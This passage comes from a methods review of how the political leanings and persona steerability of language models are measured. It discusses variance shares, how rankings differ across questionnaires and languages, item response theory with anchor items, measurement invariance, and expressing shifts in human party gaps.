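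Both can be right. Suppose model A scores 50 at baseline and model B scores 60, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. The variance between the models is 25 and the noise variance is 2.25, so differences between the models account for 92 percent of the total variance. If we add one persona that lowers both scores by 30 points and another that raises both by 30, the variance between the three prompts is 600. The models' share then falls to 4 percent, although they still differ by 10 points under every prompt.

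Bućan and colleagues concede that the large share for personas is partly a product of their design. They say the small share for models is not a product of the design, because a model whose scores did not move would have raised it. That is true, but the small share also depends on how far apart the personas are. If the personas in the example moved the scores by 60 points instead of 30 (on a scale long enough to allow it), the models' share would drop to 1 percent. A comparison of standard deviations is easier to interpret. On the economic axis in their study, the typical difference between models was about a sixth of the typical difference between personas.

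The interaction between model and persona accounted for a further 8.4 percent of the variance on the economic axis and 5.1 percent on the society axis. Steerability rankings depend on this variance because it measures how differently the models respond to the same prompts.

Neither result shows that a score transfers to another questionnaire. Bućan and colleagues used only one questionnaire, limit their claims to it and leave others to future work. Sakhawat and colleagues calculated each share within a single test, so a high value means that the test reproduces its own scores, which it could do even if those scores were consistently biased.

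Different questionnaires can rank the same model differently. The economic axes of the Political Compass and SapplyValues correlate at 0.55 across models, but recalculating from the published averages without Grok-4 gives a correlation below 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most left-wing of the 26 models on the compass but only 18th on the economic axis of 8values. GPT-5 is third on the compass, 13th on SapplyValues and second on 8values.

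Axes with similar names may measure different things. The compass's social axis has a correlation of only 0.05 with the authority axis of SapplyValues, but −0.64 with its cultural progressivism axis. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the compass axis mainly measures cultural traditionalism. An authoritarian persona prompt could therefore get a low steerability index on the compass if it made a model favour a strong state without making it culturally conservative.

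All these figures are for unsteered models. Shifts from the baseline might be easier to compare across tests than the scores themselves. If one test places every model two points further left than another, subtracting the baseline removes the difference. This doesn't work if one test stretches the scale more for some models than for others, as the compass and panel results for Gemini and GPT-5 suggest.

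### Are the scores stable on one questionnaire?

A score that changes with small details of one questionnaire can hardly carry over to another. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave the Political Compass to language models. Most forced the models to choose one of the printed answers, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. In Röttger and colleagues' own experiments, answers changed when the models had to choose an option, and changed again with slight paraphrases or in open-ended formats.

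Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, accepts the concern about forced choices but rejects the comparison to a spinning arrow, because the scores lean in a similar direction across repeated tests, models and questionnaires. This is a good reply to the charge that the scores are random, but it is less helpful for comparing steerability, because a steerability index measures how far scores move. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models lean left on all three of their instruments, but no single factor converts one instrument's shifts into another's.

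Other researchers have responded by averaging over many versions of the test. Debevc and colleagues averaged over their 300 configurations, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* averaged over 11 paraphrases for each proposition. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe those paraphrases as changes to the surrounding prompt that left the propositions alone, which would make them a milder test than the word "paraphrase" suggests. Averaging makes a model's score on one questionnaire more dependable, but it doesn't show how the model would score on another.

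Bućan and colleagues defend their use of a single questionnaire by arguing that this kind of noise distorts absolute positions more than movement from the baseline. That holds if a change of wording shifts the baseline and the steered score by the same amount. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about what moves the scores. It reports about 3,000 compass tests on several models fine-tuned on eight datasets, some political and some not. Whether the training text was political had no significant effect on the scores.

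Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed the language, the translation, the wording and finally the instrument. They gave five models the compass four times each in English, Spanish and French, sending every proposition separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. In Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models were in the opposite order from English. Unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average. Some of the reversed pairs were nearly tied to begin with, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds, but it does not support the idea that a ranking survives translation.

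Independent translations produced the same general pattern, so the official translations are not the only cause of the differences between languages. These differences remained with paraphrases and a second political questionnaire, but their size changed, and sometimes their sign. In contrast, Weeber and others, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, gave six models 239 statements from voting advice websites in five European languages and found very few significant differences. Those statements name specific policies, which may be easier to translate accurately than the compass's general maxims.

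### Item response models and anchor items

Educational testing has a standard way to separate a respondent's position from the difficulty of the questions, called item response theory. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* applies it to political bias in language models. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the two-parameter logistic model. In political terms, the probability of a conservative answer to question *i* is

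*P*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here θ is the respondent's position, and *b*ᵢ is the extremeness of the question, defined as the position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of giving a conservative answer. The value *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of that point.

Suppose a persona prompt moves a model from θ = −1 to θ = +1, and every *a*ᵢ is 1. On moderate questions with *b* = 0, the probability of a conservative answer rises from 0.27 to 0.73, a shift of 0.46. On extreme questions with *b* = 3, it rises from 0.02 to 0.12, a shift of 0.10. The range-scaled index is more than four times as large on the moderate questions, although θ shifts by two units on both questionnaires. For questions with more than two ordered answers, the paper uses the generalized partial credit model, which estimates the distances between neighbouring answers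 from the data, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" need not equal the other steps.

The unit and zero point of θ are arbitrary, so two questionnaires analysed separately give two scales that cannot be compared directly. *Anchor items*, questions that appear in both, solve this. If θ_A and θ_B are positions on the two scales, then

θ_B = *m*θ_A + *c*

where *m* is the standard deviation of the anchors' *b* values on scale B divided by their standard deviation on scale A, and *c* makes their averages agree. If the anchors are spread twice as widely on B as on A, a shift of 0.4 on A corresponds to 0.8 on B. The constant *c* cancels, because a shift is a difference between two positions on the same scale.

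The method needs many respondents to estimate the properties of each question, but most steerability studies cover fewer than ten models. Counting every combination of model and persona as a respondent would give 91 in the data of Bućan and colleagues, but these are not independent, since seven models share each persona. The logistic curve also assumes that a more left-wing respondent is always more likely to give the left-wing answer. A revolutionary who rejects a modest reform as too timid breaks that assumption. Political scientists have models for such cases, in which agreement is highest at a certain position and falls on both sides of it.

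Anchor questions have to work the same way for every model. If a proposition about church schools gets more agreement from one model family than from another with the same overall position, it has *differential item functioning* and makes a poor anchor. Item response models can detect this problem. For steerability, researchers would need to check for it between baseline and steered answers as well as between models.

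### Measurement invariance

The general condition behind these checks is *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same underlying position have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. The groups can be countries, languages, models, or people and models. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses this definition by the statistician William Meredith.

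Comparing shifts requires less than this. If a question's average answer is a straight-line function of the underlying position ξ, with intercept τ and slope λ (called the loading), then

shift in the answer = λ(ξ_steered − ξ_baseline) + (τ_steered − τ_baseline)

When the persona prompt changes only the model's position, the second part is zero. Two models' shifts are then comparable if both models have the same λ, even if one generally agrees more readily. This weaker condition is called metric invariance. But if the prompt also makes a model more inclined to agree, τ changes too and distorts the measured shift.

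Personality questionnaires have mostly failed such tests when given to language models. Contreras reviews work by Dorner and others on three models. The models agreed with statements for a trait and with statements against it, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers did not group into the five traits that appear in human data. The usual measure of internal consistency was still high, so a high value does not guarantee that a questionnaire works. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between average agreement with the statements for a trait and average agreement with those against it. These are between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, as expected, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in language models.

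People score much the same on different versions of a test. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 for people across versions of two personality tests, where 1 means perfect agreement. The four language models in the study were generally less consistent.

Requiring strict invariance before any comparison would be unreasonable, because human surveys often lack it too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* notes that value scores from the World Values Survey may not be comparable outside rich post-industrial democracies, though the value questions in the European Social Survey do better. According to *GYROval*, the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Meuleman and others reply that ignoring violations distorts results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues check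 whether a conclusion holds when the language or instrument changes, rather than running a full test of invariance, which is more practical for an audit of a few models.

### Units taken from people

A shift can also be expressed as a multiple of the gap between groups of people, which corrects for questions on which the groups don't differ and the model doesn't shift. Suppose that on the ten moderate questions from the first example, Democrats give three conservative answers on average and Republicans give seven. The gap between the parties is four answers, and the persona prompt also moved the model by four answers, so the shift is one party gap. If members of neither party give a conservative answer to the ten extreme questions, adding those questions halves both the model's index and the party gap as a share of all questions, so the shift is still one party gap.

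Two indices of 0.4 can represent different shifts when measured in party gaps. On a 20-point scale, an index of 0.4 is a shift of 8 points, or about 1.3 party gaps if the parties are 6 points apart. On a 100-point scale, it is a shift of 40 points, or two party gaps if the parties are 20 points apart.

To use this unit, researchers need representative human answers to the same questions in the same format. Pew has such answers for its panel questions, but the questions Törnberg and Schimmel used date from 2017 to 2021, and the party gap from those years may not match the gap in 2026. Some other common units can be mistaken for measures of how much people differ. For example, Song and colleagues divide shifts on value questionnaires by the standard deviation across the ten values within a single baseline profile. This converts different answer scales to the same unit, but that standard deviation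 measures how much one respondent's values differ from each other rather than how much people differ.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) combines human units with anchor items. Its researchers had 43 models vote on the same bills as members of Congress, decide the same cases as Supreme Court justices and answer the same survey questions as a representative sample of voters. Every question is an anchor because both humans and models answered it, so each model can be placed on the same scale as real politicians, judges and voters. A steerability study could use this scale to report that a persona prompt moved a model, say, half the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress. It would still need to choose its baseline carefully, because the models in the 2025 study answered in assigned roles, such as an American voter, and so were already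 under a mild persona prompt.
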